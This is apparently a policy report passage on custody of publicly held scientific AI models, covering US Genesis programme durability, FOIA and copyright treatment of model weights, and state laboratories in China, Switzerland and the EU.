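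Congress cancelled the collider, although Reagan had approved it and George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton had both supported it. By then the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel. The case shows the risk of relying on half-built infrastructure, because physicists can't run experiments with a quarter of a ring. Support had also narrowed once the government chose Texas, since states that had hoped to host the collider lost their main reason to fund it.

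The three programs that survived delivered useful results in stages. The weapons laboratories received a series of computers, each useful before the next arrived. The Exascale project improved programs that scientists were already using, and the NAIRR pilot began with resources that agencies and companies already had. All three also worked through an established agency with its own budget, which is probably why the NAIRR pilot outlasted the order directing the National Science Foundation to start it. The CREATE AI Act, which would make the pilot permanent, has passed the House Science Committee but is not yet law.

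Genesis shares some of these advantages. AIP reports that the first 278 projects involve 342 institutions, so many members of Congress have a local reason to support it, and a project on enzymes does not depend on one about fusion. But Genesis relies heavily on partners that can leave. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, and the company could decline to offer more when those run out.

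Six cases can't establish which of these features mattered. There are 20 ways to choose three programmes out of six, so a feature that three of them share by chance will match the three survivors exactly one time in 20. Anyone who tries 20 such features should expect one perfect match by luck. The programmes also differed in size, purpose and political support. A small pilot may survive mainly because nobody thinks it worth cancelling, so its survival would be weak evidence that a programme with a proposed budget of more than $1 billion a year would last.

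### Keeping the model, changing its use

Stockpile computing has also kept roughly the same purpose for 30 years, because the United States did not resume explosive tests and the laboratories kept needing the computers. A general scientific model has no such stable purpose, because the same weights can be used for vaccine research one year and a weapons programme the next.

If an Office of Science laboratory offered open and restricted versions of a virus model in 2029, a new Secretary of Energy could close the accounts of foreign scientists, put military projects first or remove the filter from the open version. The laboratory would keep the same weights, machine, contractor and budget, so someone who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that the arrangement had survived the election.

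This kind of change can happen quickly. Trump's order to stop using Claude affected several agencies within a day. Changes at Genesis have been milder so far, although the mission added a challenge on weapons components within its first year.

Elections are meant to change some government priorities. If voters choose a government that cares more about climate science than fusion, the model's custodian should be able to give climate scientists more time on it. Safeguards, such as vetting users and checking dangerous answers, have a stronger case for stability because one lapse could do permanent harm. Congress could write the safeguards into a statute, leave the choice of fields to the administration, and require 60 days' public notice before anyone weakened a filter. For secret models, the notice would go to the relevant committees instead.

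An independent board whose members serve long, overlapping terms could also slow a sudden change. But the board would be less independent if the President could dismiss its members, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while lawsuits over their dismissals continued. Even a board protected from dismissal would have to rely on laboratory staff to report changes, because the contractor would control the computer.

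### When funding lapses

If Congress passes neither a spending bill nor a stopgap, agencies must suspend much of their work. The longest full shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 (NerdWallet, *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*). A partial shutdown in 2026 lasted 76 days, but it affected the Department of Homeland Security, not the DOE. The DOE already had its money for the year because Trump had signed its spending bill on 23 January (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development*).

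In a government shutdown, the people who guard a model's weights and run its computers would probably stay for some weeks, but many of the federal officials who supervise them or decide on clearances and security risks might be furloughed. Employees who protect life and property can keep working, and agencies can continue to spend money that has not expired. In October 2025 the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400, while contractors kept running the weapons laboratories with funds left over from earlier appropriations.

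If a hazardous model kept answering questions while its reviewers were at home during a shutdown, a safeguard would be removed without anyone deciding to remove it. A laboratory could instead set the model to stop whenever too few reviewers were on duty. That would be safer, but it would also cut off vaccine researchers, so in an epidemic the DOE would need to class the reviewers as essential. The department does not seem to have published a plan for AI models in a shutdown.

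Congress could easily fund basic protection in advance through a reserve that never expires. Assuming that guarding and maintaining a model costs $10 million a year, the reserve would need about $1.2 million to cover a 43-day funding lapse and about $2.1 million to cover a 76-day one. Commercial models would need separate arrangements, because a lapse can delay payments and contract changes even when a contract is already funded.

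If the program were cancelled permanently, someone would have to decide whether to keep or delete its virus models, a harder question than a shutdown would raise. The Super Collider's empty tunnel posed little danger after Congress cancelled the project, but somebody would have to guard an abandoned virus model for as long as a copy existed. Deleting every copy would end the risk of theft from the laboratory, but it would also destroy something that might have helped in the next epidemic. Nothing public about Genesis seems to settle who would decide.

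## Copyright and public records law applied to model weights

Ownership of an abandoned virus model's weights partly determines who may delete the model, license it to a company or post it online. Public records law determines whether someone who requests the weights from the DOE can force the department to release them. No court appears to have ruled on either issue for model weights, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about software and databases.

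### Who owns the weights

Under section 105 of the Copyright Act (US Code, *Subject matter of copyright*, 2019), the US government has no copyright in its own works, but it can hold copyrights that others transfer to it. Gorman explains in *Government Works* that a government work is one that a federal officer or employee prepares as part of official duties. Anyone in the United States may therefore copy a program written by federal staff at the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Section 105 does not apply to a program written by an engineer at Livermore, because the engineer works for a contractor.

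At the contractor-operated laboratories, ownership depends mainly on the contract. In the early 1990s, Sandia's contract gave the government control of the rights to whatever the laboratory invented or wrote. Sandia could ask to keep those rights if it planned to commercialise the work, and the government then received a nonexclusive licence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this arrangement in *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), and DOE contracts still follow much the same pattern. Under a standard notice on laboratory software, the government may copy and adapt the software but may not distribute it to the public until an initial period, often five years, has passed.

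The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a licence and can, in rare cases, force the owner to license the patent to someone else. Agencies may make an exception for DOE facilities that mainly serve nuclear weapons or naval reactors. A large company usually needs a waiver from the DOE to keep title to its inventions. A patent could cover a new training method or a molecule that a model designed, but it is very unlikely to cover the weights, because a list of numbers is not a process, a machine or a material.

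Model weights probably cannot be copyrighted. Copyright protects a human author's creative choices. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes weights as the result of training, and no engineer chooses the value of any particular one. The expense of training does not make them copyrightable either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the effort of compiling a telephone directory was not enough to give it copyright protection.

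The objection to copyright in model weights seems stronger than the best reply to it, though a court could disagree. The reply is that engineers choose the data, the design and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses the light and the angle and leaves the camera to record the image. But a photographer can roughly foresee the picture, while nobody can foresee how a change in the data will affect a particular weight.

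If copyright does not cover model weights, the DOE's permission to claim it does not help a contractor, who would have to rely on secrecy and on contracts with the people who receive the file. These are useful against a dishonest licensee but give little protection once the file has spread across the internet.

### When a file is an agency record

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and it generally can't favour one requester over another. If the DOE had to give a virus model to a vaccine researcher, it would also have to give it to someone who intended to use it for harm.

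The Freedom of Information Act covers only "agency records", which the Supreme Court has defined in two main cases. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study by a private group with federal funding. The Court held that the data were not agency records because the government had never used its right to obtain them. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Court held that the agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives, regardless of who wrote it. The Justice Department therefore had to release copies of tax rulings written by courts, which it had received in the course of its work.

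A contract can turn a private body's files into agency records by making them government property. Under 10 CFR 1004.3 (Department of Energy, 2022), if a contract gives the government ownership of the contractor's records, the DOE must release them on request unless a FOIA exemption applies, even when the only copy is at the contractor's site. If the contractor certifies that releasing technical data would harm its commercial value, the DOE releases the data only if the government itself has a copy and no exemption applies. A laboratory that sent the DOE a backup of its weights for safekeeping could therefore lose this protection.

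The same regulation includes a commitment to maximise disclosure of records about public health and safety. Its drafters were probably thinking of contamination and accidents, but someone requesting a virus model could cite it too.

#### Tapes and video software

In 1975 a company used the Freedom of Information Act to request magnetic tapes from the National Library of Medicine that listed about two million medical articles. The library sold the tapes for $50,000, and the company sent $500 to cover copying. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the library in *SDC Development Corp. v. Mathews* (1976). It reasoned that Congress had passed the act mainly to open up documents about how agencies are organised and make decisions. It also reasoned that releasing the tapes for the cost of copying would defeat a separate law that let the library set its own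 prices.

*Gilmore* applied this reasoning to a DOE laboratory. John Gilmore requested CLERVER, video-conferencing software from Sandia, and intended to put it on the internet. The court gave several reasons for refusing:

- The DOE did not control CLERVER, because Sandia held the copyright and the government's licence was only for government use.
- Sandia was not an agency, because its own managers ran the laboratory from day to day.
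- The software revealed nothing about how the DOE made decisions.
- Publication would have harmed Sandia commercially. It had earned about $164,000 in royalties, and nobody would pay for software that was free online.

If copyright does not protect model weights and a laboratory's contract makes its records government property, little may restrict the Department of Energy's (DOE's) control of the weights. Even where a copyright exists, the DOE may gain the right to distribute the weights when the initial period of its licence ends.

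The point about decision-making would help the DOE withhold a model of virus genetics, but not a model that ranked grant applications or flagged employees as security risks. *Gilmore* distinguishes two earlier cases in which courts treated software as an agency record. In one case the program was necessary to understand the data in a government study, and in the other an agency used the program to decide how to carry out audits.

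Unlike video software, a trained model retains information from its training data. This could matter under the test in the Department of Energy's *Case No. VFA-0254* (1997), an internal appeal after a DOE office refused to release a program for detecting computer intrusions. University of California staff had written the program at Livermore. The appeals office explained that a program counts as a record if it preserves information rather than just giving people access to it. It sent the case back because the local office had not applied this test or explained how release would harm the university. The program appeared to meet both parts of the Supreme Court's test.

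A 1996 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, which took effect in March 1997, makes it harder to argue that the act doesn't cover software. It extended the definition of a record to electronic formats, and the Justice Department said at the time that this appeared to include software. Requesters can also sue in Washington, near the records or near home, so the DOE can't count on having a case decided under the Ninth Circuit's approach.

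### Grounds for refusing

FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy wanted to withhold maps that showed how far explosions at an ammunition depot could reach. It relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, which lower courts had stretched to cover sensitive material. The Supreme Court rejected that reading. In 1997 the DOE's appeals office had suggested that the same exemption might cover the intrusion detector. To withhold a hazardous model today, the DOE would need a different exemption, one that applies to the model for a reason other than its danger.

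#### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, allows officials to classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it concerns weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters related to national security. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security, or classify information to hide mistakes.

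A model of how viruses escape antibodies could fall on either side of that line. If the DOE had left the model unclassified, the department could still classify it after receiving a request, as long as a senior official took part personally. Judges usually defer to agencies on the likely harm from release, so the DOE would have a good chance of winning if it could explain how the model might help someone make a weapon.

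#### Other statutes

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The Atomic Energy Act is such a statute for Restricted Data, so the DOE would not need to classify a model that revealed how to build a warhead before withholding it. The act also protects some unclassified nuclear information, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes. The act does not protect information about biology or chemistry. A technology-transfer law can exempt commercially valuable results of joint research with a company for up to five years.

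Agencies often claim the two exemptions together, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did in *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

#### Trade secrets and confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. "Person" includes companies but not federal agencies. According to the Department of Justice, courts in Washington, D.C., define "trade secret" narrowly, so a company would probably describe its weights as confidential commercial information instead.

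The standard of confidentiality has become easier to meet since *Gilmore*. The court there asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get information in future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm requirement. Information now qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private, at least if the government has promised to do the same. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, criticises the decision for helping companies hide health risks and failures of oversight, but she finds hope in two later appeals rulings that limit its effect. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from release before withholding most kinds of record.

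Two recent cases suggest how courts would treat a company's model. Anduril, a defence company, had patents on a machine-learning system, but a court still protected its user guide because the patents did not disclose how the system worked (Department of Justice summary). In *Greenspan v. DOT* (Department of Justice, 2025), a man seeking Tesla's data from a regulator pointed to leaks of similar information, but the court noted that Tesla's own data could still be private. By the same logic, a leak of one version of a model would not oblige the government to release the next.

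### Sharing policies and recent requests

Federal policy on sharing code mostly concerns sharing between agencies. The SHARE IT Act of December 2024 requires agencies to share custom-built source code with each other, with exceptions for classified code and national security systems. Source code consists of instructions that people write, so the law probably doesn't cover weights. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, directs agencies to share models and weights across government and encourages public release where possible, again with exceptions for security. It is unclear how far the memorandum applies to research models at contractor-operated laboratories. Neither the act nor the memorandum gives members of the public the right to demand a model.

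People have filed FOIA requests about government AI, but apparently none for model weights. Tax Notes (2024) reported that the Internal Revenue Service had refused to release the data it used to train and test its algorithms for choosing audits. Tax Notes' publisher, Tax Analysts, also asked for "data cards" that describe the agency's AI models. On 14 October 2026 a judge in Washington ruled partly for each side, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. This is the closest thing to a ruling on weights, but it concerns documentation. The agency relied on an exemption for law enforcement techniques, which would not normally apply to a scientific model.

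According to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024), the Defense Department withheld 5,000 pages about its AI from a journalist, saying they concerned critical infrastructure. A judge found this explanation inadequate but did not order the pages released at that stage.

### Three models

The table applies the law to three models that a laboratory might hold.

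| Model | Settled | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by federal employees | No US copyright; the DOE created the file and controls it | Weights count as a record |
| Trained by Livermore's contractor staff | Section 105 does not apply; files that the contract makes government property fall under the DOE's rule | Weights have a copyright to claim; a model nobody sells has commercial value |
| OpenAI's, on Venado at Los Alamos | Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information | The DOE does not control its copy |

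#### Trained by federal employees

Suppose federal chemists at the National Energy Technology Laboratory train a model to design industrial catalysts, then discover that it can also plan the synthesis of nerve agents. Nobody has a US copyright in the weights. Someone requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act would argue that they are an agency record, since the Department of Energy created the file and controls its use. The department could reply, following the Ninth Circuit, that the weights reveal nothing about how the agency operates, but a court in Washington, D.C., might not accept this.

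Exemption 4 would not help the DOE much, because the department did not obtain the weights from an outside person. If the weights had commercial value, the DOE might be able to withhold them temporarily under a privilege for the government's own business information. For lasting protection, it would have to classify the model, and a court would probably uphold the classification. If the model could design only harmless catalysts, the DOE would have no obvious reason to withhold the weights, and the public would have a good chance of getting them.

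#### Trained by Livermore's contractor staff

The virus model is a harder case if Livermore's staff train it. The contractor could ask the DOE for permission to claim copyright and certify that release would harm the model's commercial value. If the DOE held no copy, its rule would then let it refuse the public records request. *Gilmore* also supports refusal, but it is a single trial court decision that other judges need not follow.

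That defence works best for a model the contractor wants to sell. If the model were too dangerous to license to anyone, the contractor could hardly certify that publication would lose it customers. Exemption 4 would fit poorly for the same reason, since its purpose, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, is to protect businesses from competitive disadvantage. Unless the DOE classified the weights, a dangerous model would therefore have weaker protection than a commercial one. The DOE could classify them in response to the request, however, so the public would probably still not get them.

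#### OpenAI's weights on Venado

The DOE would have the strongest case for withholding OpenAI's o3. The nearest precedent is a 1996 ruling about a legal database that the Justice Department used under licence from the publisher West. The licence restricted the department's use of West's material, so the court held that the department did not control the material and that it was not an agency record. OpenAI's agreement is not public, but it presumably forbids the laboratory to give the weights away. Even if a court found that the DOE controlled the laboratory's copy, Exemption 4 would almost certainly apply, because OpenAI keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model.

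The answer could change if Los Alamos trained the model further. Let *w* be the weights that OpenAI delivered and *w*′ the weights after further training at the laboratory. The laboratory's own contribution is then

Δ = *w*′ − *w*,

a file of differences that someone with the original weights could add back to them. A requester might argue that Δ belongs to the government even though *w* belongs to OpenAI. FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part, and here subtraction would separate the two exactly. But Δ is useless without *w*, and it might reveal something about OpenAI's model. If the laboratory had trained on Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act would protect Δ anyway.

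Records about the model are easier to obtain than the model itself. A requester could ask for the agreement with OpenAI, the rules for approving uses, or the number of people with accounts. The DOE might black out prices and details of secret projects, but it would have to justify each deletion.

### Accountability and release

Openness laws would do the most damage if the DOE released a hazardous model by mistake. *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (American Society of Access Professionals, 2026) describes a July 2025 ruling that let the federal firearms agency demand the return of information it should have withheld. An appeal is pending. Even if the ruling is upheld, it would help little with model weights, because strangers could have copied the file thousands of times before a judge read the request.

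Classification prevents such a mistake, but it also hides much of what the public would need to judge the laboratory, such as how often the model gave dangerous answers or whether officials had removed a filter. The order on classification forbids classifying records merely to prevent embarrassment, but an outsider who can't see the records will find it hard to prove that motive.

Most of this oversight does not require the weights. Citizens can learn almost nothing from a list of numbers, but they can use contracts, test results and incident reports to judge whether the custodian is competent. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit for records other than weights. The group wants the rules under which the White House reviews advanced models before release, the names of the participating companies and the legal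 basis for the scheme, none of which would help anyone make a virus spread.

Documents are limited as evidence because the laboratory writes them. Someone has to test the model to find out whether its filter works, but FOIA can provide only copies of records. It can't give an independent biologist supervised access to the model.

FOIA is also slow. The DOE took nearly five months to refuse Gilmore's first request, although the law then allowed ten working days. The court did not rule until more than four years after he made the request, which is long enough for most AI models to become obsolete.

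Congress could exempt from disclosure the weights of models that fail a defined safety test, and require the custodian to publish test results, the number of users and any change to the filters. It could also give outside examiners the right to question the model without taking a copy. The DOE would then have less reason to classify everything about a model to protect its weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also recommends that Congress act, arguing that courts are more likely to uphold rules with clear statutory authority. But it proposes freeing AI regulators from much of ordinary administrative law so that they can move faster. This would deprive the public of some of its best ways to challenge them.

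## State laboratories in China and public institutions in Europe

Shanghai AI Laboratory has already posted the weights of its main scientific models online, so a public records request for them would be pointless. Other state-backed laboratories in China have also published models, as have the Swiss universities that built the Apertus language model. Like the DOE laboratories, these institutions use public money and large computers. But they mostly build and distribute models, so it is doubtful that "custodian" is the right word for them.

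### The laboratories' role in AI Plus

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy aims to spread AI through most of the economy and lists science first among six priority areas. It calls for large scientific models, shared datasets and AI upgrades to major research facilities, a list similar to the one in the Genesis order. It also supports open-source AI.

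The laboratories' role is to supply models and computing that universities and companies can build on. *China's latest AI scientific model highlights unique open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents open models as a way for China to become technologically stronger through cooperation. This is good evidence of the government's intended message, but not of how each laboratory behaves. Peng Cheng Laboratory says it opened its own language model for a more practical reason, to attract people to Chinese chips and software.

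### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei

The Guangdong provincial and Shenzhen city governments set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The laboratory is a "new type of research and development institution", a Chinese category that generally has more freedom over pay and hiring than older state institutes. The DOE's contractor-operated laboratories have similar freedom, but no outside contractor runs Peng Cheng for the government.

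The laboratory's main computer, Cloud Brain II, uses Huawei processors. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) gave its target speed as 1,000 petaflops, or 10^18 calculations a second. The figure probably refers to the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, so it can't be compared with El Capitan's 1.809 exaflops. Huawei and the laboratory formed a joint research team in April 2022, according to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022). MindSpore is Huawei's software for training AI models.

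In April 2021 the laboratory and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 2,048 Huawei processors, according to *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on AI for psychological counselling. The paper also reports that the 200-billion-weight version is not open source. But *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System* (2020), by the laboratory's director, Gao, lists the data, algorithm, model and service as open for both that version and a smaller one. Gao may have counted a model as open if outsiders could apply to use it.

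The laboratory's later model, PengCheng Mind, builds on PanGu-α and comes in versions with 7 billion and 201 billion weights. Peng Cheng Laboratory describes it as open source, but people have to apply to try the advanced version. The laboratory had trained the model on 1.5 trillion text fragments and was still training it when it posted this description. By the 6*ND* rule, the larger version had taken

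6 × (2.01 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

At 40 per cent of its target speed, Cloud Brain II would need about 52 days for this and nearly eight years for a model at the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Peng Cheng could therefore build a large model in 2021 or 2023 but would need much more hardware to build a leading general model today. MERICS reports that Cloud Brain also helped Huawei and Baidu train language models and that the laboratory now helps people run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips.

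#### Military links and the US export list

On 6 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Peng Cheng on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials will refuse licences for Peng Cheng by default. In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses the laboratory and six other Chinese organisations of acquiring American goods for military modernisation. It also links them to work including the development of hypersonic weapons and the modelling of weapons damage.

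The notice gives these reasons for all seven together, so it does not show which activities involved Peng Cheng. Several of the others are optics institutes or companies that do quite different work. MERICS describes Peng Cheng's cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, and says the Chinese military is believed to use it to rehearse offensive operations. Fang Binxing, who led the creation of the range and of China's internet censorship system, has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more effective. This makes military use plausible, but does not directly show that soldiers use the range or that PanGu-α has a military version.

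The listing makes it harder for Peng Cheng to buy American chips, but the laboratory had chosen Huawei chips years earlier. The listing does not stop Americans from downloading what the laboratory publishes. Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that the department later listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another builder of open models, and that the academy called the decision a mistake.

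Zhejiang Laboratory and Shanghai AI Laboratory do not appear to be on the list. Their absence is only weak evidence that American officials consider them harmless, because the department added no organisations between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

### Zhejiang Laboratory's models in orbit

The technology company Alibaba helped found Zhejiang Laboratory in Hangzhou, which it opened in September 2017 with the provincial government and Zhejiang University, according to *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab* (Dou, 2017). All three invested in the laboratory. Its director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business. A DOE laboratory must stay free of conflicts of interest, but it isn't clear what rule applies at Zhejiang, or whether Wang still has a financial interest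 in Alibaba.

Zhejiang Lab's *Introduction of Computational Earth&Space Science Center* (2026) lists a general science foundation model, the astronomy project OneAstronomy, and GeoGPT, an AI system for the earth sciences. The laboratory calls them "public technological products" and has set up a committee to govern GeoGPT. The size of the general science model and the terms for outside use of its weights are unclear.

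The laboratory's most unusual project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites that run AI models in orbit. *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) explains the purpose with an estimate that one satellite observing the Earth can produce 0.1 petabytes of data a day. To send all of it to the ground, the satellite would have to transmit continuously at

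(0.1 × 10^15 × 8) / 86,400 ≈ 9.3 gigabits a second.

If it could reach a ground station for only a tenth of the day, it would need ten times that speed. A model on board could instead find the flooded fields in an image and send down only their positions.

China launched the first 12 satellites of a computing constellation on 14 May 2025. Zhao (2025) reported a plan for thousands of satellites that would together perform 10^18 operations a second. By February 2026 the satellites in orbit had formed a network and had ten AI models on board, according to *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). The company ADA Space is developing the constellation with the laboratory (China in Space, *Chinese Firms Announce Space Access Initiative, Detail Computing Constellation*).

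Storing model weights in orbit protects that copy from physical theft, but the operators presumably keep another copy on the ground, and they control the satellites by radio. The constellation is more like a DOE user facility than secure storage. In July 2026 Wang offered to open it to researchers worldwide under an "Olive Leaf Initiative", according to *UN SDGs face setbacks, China's shared constellation offers new approach* (2026). If that happens, someone will have to decide whose models can run on the satellites and what they may be used to detect, since a model that detects flooded fields could be retrained to detect warships. The laboratory does not seem to have published rules for this.

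### Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government helped establish in 2020, has the best-documented scientific models of the three. Its Intern-S1 can read text, images, molecular formulas, protein sequences and measurements over time, such as seismic signals. The table shows how the series has developed.

| Model | Technical report or model page | Weights | Starting point |
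|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | August 2025 | 241 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | March 2026 | 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, small version | 2026 | 35 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, large version | August 2026 | 397 billion | Unclear |

Much of Intern-S1's ability comes from Alibaba. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory took the company's published language model, added its own image model, and continued training on 5 trillion text fragments, about half of them scientific. Alibaba had already used about 36 trillion, so the laboratory contributed roughly an eighth of the total training text. This is a cheap way for a public institution to get a strong scientific model. Alibaba can't take back the weights it has published, but it could stop publishing new ones. The laboratory would then have to pay for a much larger training run or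 fall behind.

The laboratory reports that Intern-S1 beat leading commercial models at tasks including planning the synthesis of molecules and predicting the stability of crystals. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a successor four times as large that covers more than 100 specialised tasks. Soon afterwards the laboratory reported that the 35-billion-weight model achieved similar results on several core scientific tasks (see *Intern-S2-Preview* by InternLM, the name under which the laboratory publishes its models). These results come from the developer's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in choosing ones that its models did well on. If the last result holds up, a university could run a model with much of Intern-S1-Pro's scientific ability on one or two AI chips.

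State media have made bolder claims. A mathematician working with the laboratory has announced a proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a 1995 problem about chaotic systems. Global Times' *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem* reports that Intern-S2 explored many branches of the proof while the researchers chose the direction, and that two teams at Peking University checked the result by computer. Such a check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but it does not show how much of it the model produced.

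#### Adding knowledge without changing the model

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a method that could matter for custody. The developers left the 397-billion-weight model untouched and attached a separate "memory" of 4 billion weights trained on biology. Both parts predict the next fragment of the answer, and a third, very small component decides how far to trust each. If *λ* is the share of trust given to the memory, the combined probability of a fragment is

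*p* = (1 − *λ*) × *p*(model) + *λ* × *p*(memory).

If the main model gives the correct fragment a probability of 10 per cent and the memory gives it 80 per cent, the combined probability with *λ* = 0.5 is 45 per cent. The memory is about 1 per cent of the main model's size, and it raised the average score on a biology test modestly, from 56.92 to 60.32.

A laboratory could use this method to publish a general model and keep a memory about dangerous viruses on an isolated computer. Most scientists would have the general model, and only vetted virologists could query the model with the memory attached. But anyone with suitable data could train their own memory and attach it to the published weights. The restricted memory would also be easy to steal, because its four billion weights, at one byte each, could be copied over a one-megabit-per-second connection in about nine hours.

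The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, released version 2.0 of its ScienceOne model on 17 July 2026 (Xinhua, *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model*, 2026). Liu and Fan (2026), in *磐石·科学基础大模型2.0持续探索科学智能新范式*, report that its developers trained it on eight million examples of scientific reasoning and that more than 30 universities, institutes and state companies use it. Researchers can also order specialised models and agents. Because the academy provides a service as well as the model itself, it can presumably see some of the questions users ask.

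### Builders, distributors and custodians

Shanghai AI Laboratory released its Intern-S1 model under the Apache 2.0 licence (InternLM, *Intern-S1*), which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The download page is on Hugging Face, an American site. The laboratory had all five functions of custody until the release, when it gave up most of them. It cannot decide who uses a downloaded copy, see what users ask it or switch it off.

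The laboratory could still judge dangers before release. It included safety examples in Intern-S2-Preview's training, and in July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe AI risks. But a test before release can't catch a danger that someone creates later by training the model further, and users can remove the refusals the model learned. An institution that publishes weights has to judge the dangers correctly before release, because it can't tighten a filter after a mistake as it could if it had kept them.

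Openness has large benefits too. The virologist planning next year's vaccine could download Intern-S1 without a clearance, a grant or a citizenship check. At one byte per weight, the model would fit on three AI chips of the kind used in Venado, which a university could afford. It might be less accurate than a specialised virus model, but nobody would delay her work. Open access would also let someone planning an epidemic download the model.

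"Custodian" fits Peng Cheng better, at least for the version of PengCheng Mind that people must apply to use. It could also fit any of these laboratories that has unpublished models. There seems to be no public list of such models, and no reliable account of what AI the Chinese military holds or where. Published models are weak evidence of either, because a laboratory doing secret work would have good reason to publish only its harmless models. The United States is more open about this, since Los Alamos announced which model it had installed on its classified network.

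### Apertus and its data recipe

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the general language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion text fragments from more than 1,000 languages, using Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with the same kind of Nvidia chip as Venado.

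Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, like Intern-S1, but its Swiss developers started from random weights instead of a company's model. They published the training code, intermediate versions of the weights and the scripts that assemble the training data. They also left websites out of that data if the owners had asked AI developers not to use them.

The data recipe lets outsiders check what went into the model. If a laboratory wanted to publish a version of a biology model without dangerous knowledge, independent biologists could use the recipe to confirm that the laboratory had removed the papers on how viruses spread. For a model that did contain such knowledge, the recipe would be almost as sensitive as the weights, because another developer could use it to build a copy.

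Apertus also gives a rough price for independence from companies. The larger version took about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is a sixteenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, Venado could do the same in about ten weeks. A DOE laboratory could therefore train a model like Apertus if it gave up one machine for a season. The result would be well behind the leading commercial models, though perhaps good enough as the base for a specialised scientific one.

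### RAISE

The European Commission announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in October 2025 as part of a strategy for AI in science. It grew out of a 2024 proposal by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, for a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does for particle physics. The Commission describes RAISE as a virtual institute that brings together money, data, computing and researchers from existing institutions, and it has no central laboratory.

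The RAISE pilot began with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Commission also planned to spend €600 million on computing for scientists, including time on the very large AI data centres it wants companies and governments to build. By comparison, the DOE's first Genesis call for projects offered $293 million. RAISE could pay for a powerful scientific model, but the team that won the grant would probably hold the weights. The EU has generally encouraged publicly funded researchers to share their results, so many models funded by RAISE may end up online.

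The table applies the five functions of custody to each institution.

| | Holding the weights | Running the machines | Admitting users | Judging questions and answers | Setting the purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE laboratories | The laboratory or a company | The laboratory or a cloud company | Laboratory and federal officials | Company filters, and reviewers on classified networks | The DOE and the NNSA |
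| Peng Cheng | The laboratory; anyone, for published versions | The laboratory, with Huawei's hardware | The laboratory, for the advanced PengCheng Mind | Not public | Governments, presumably |
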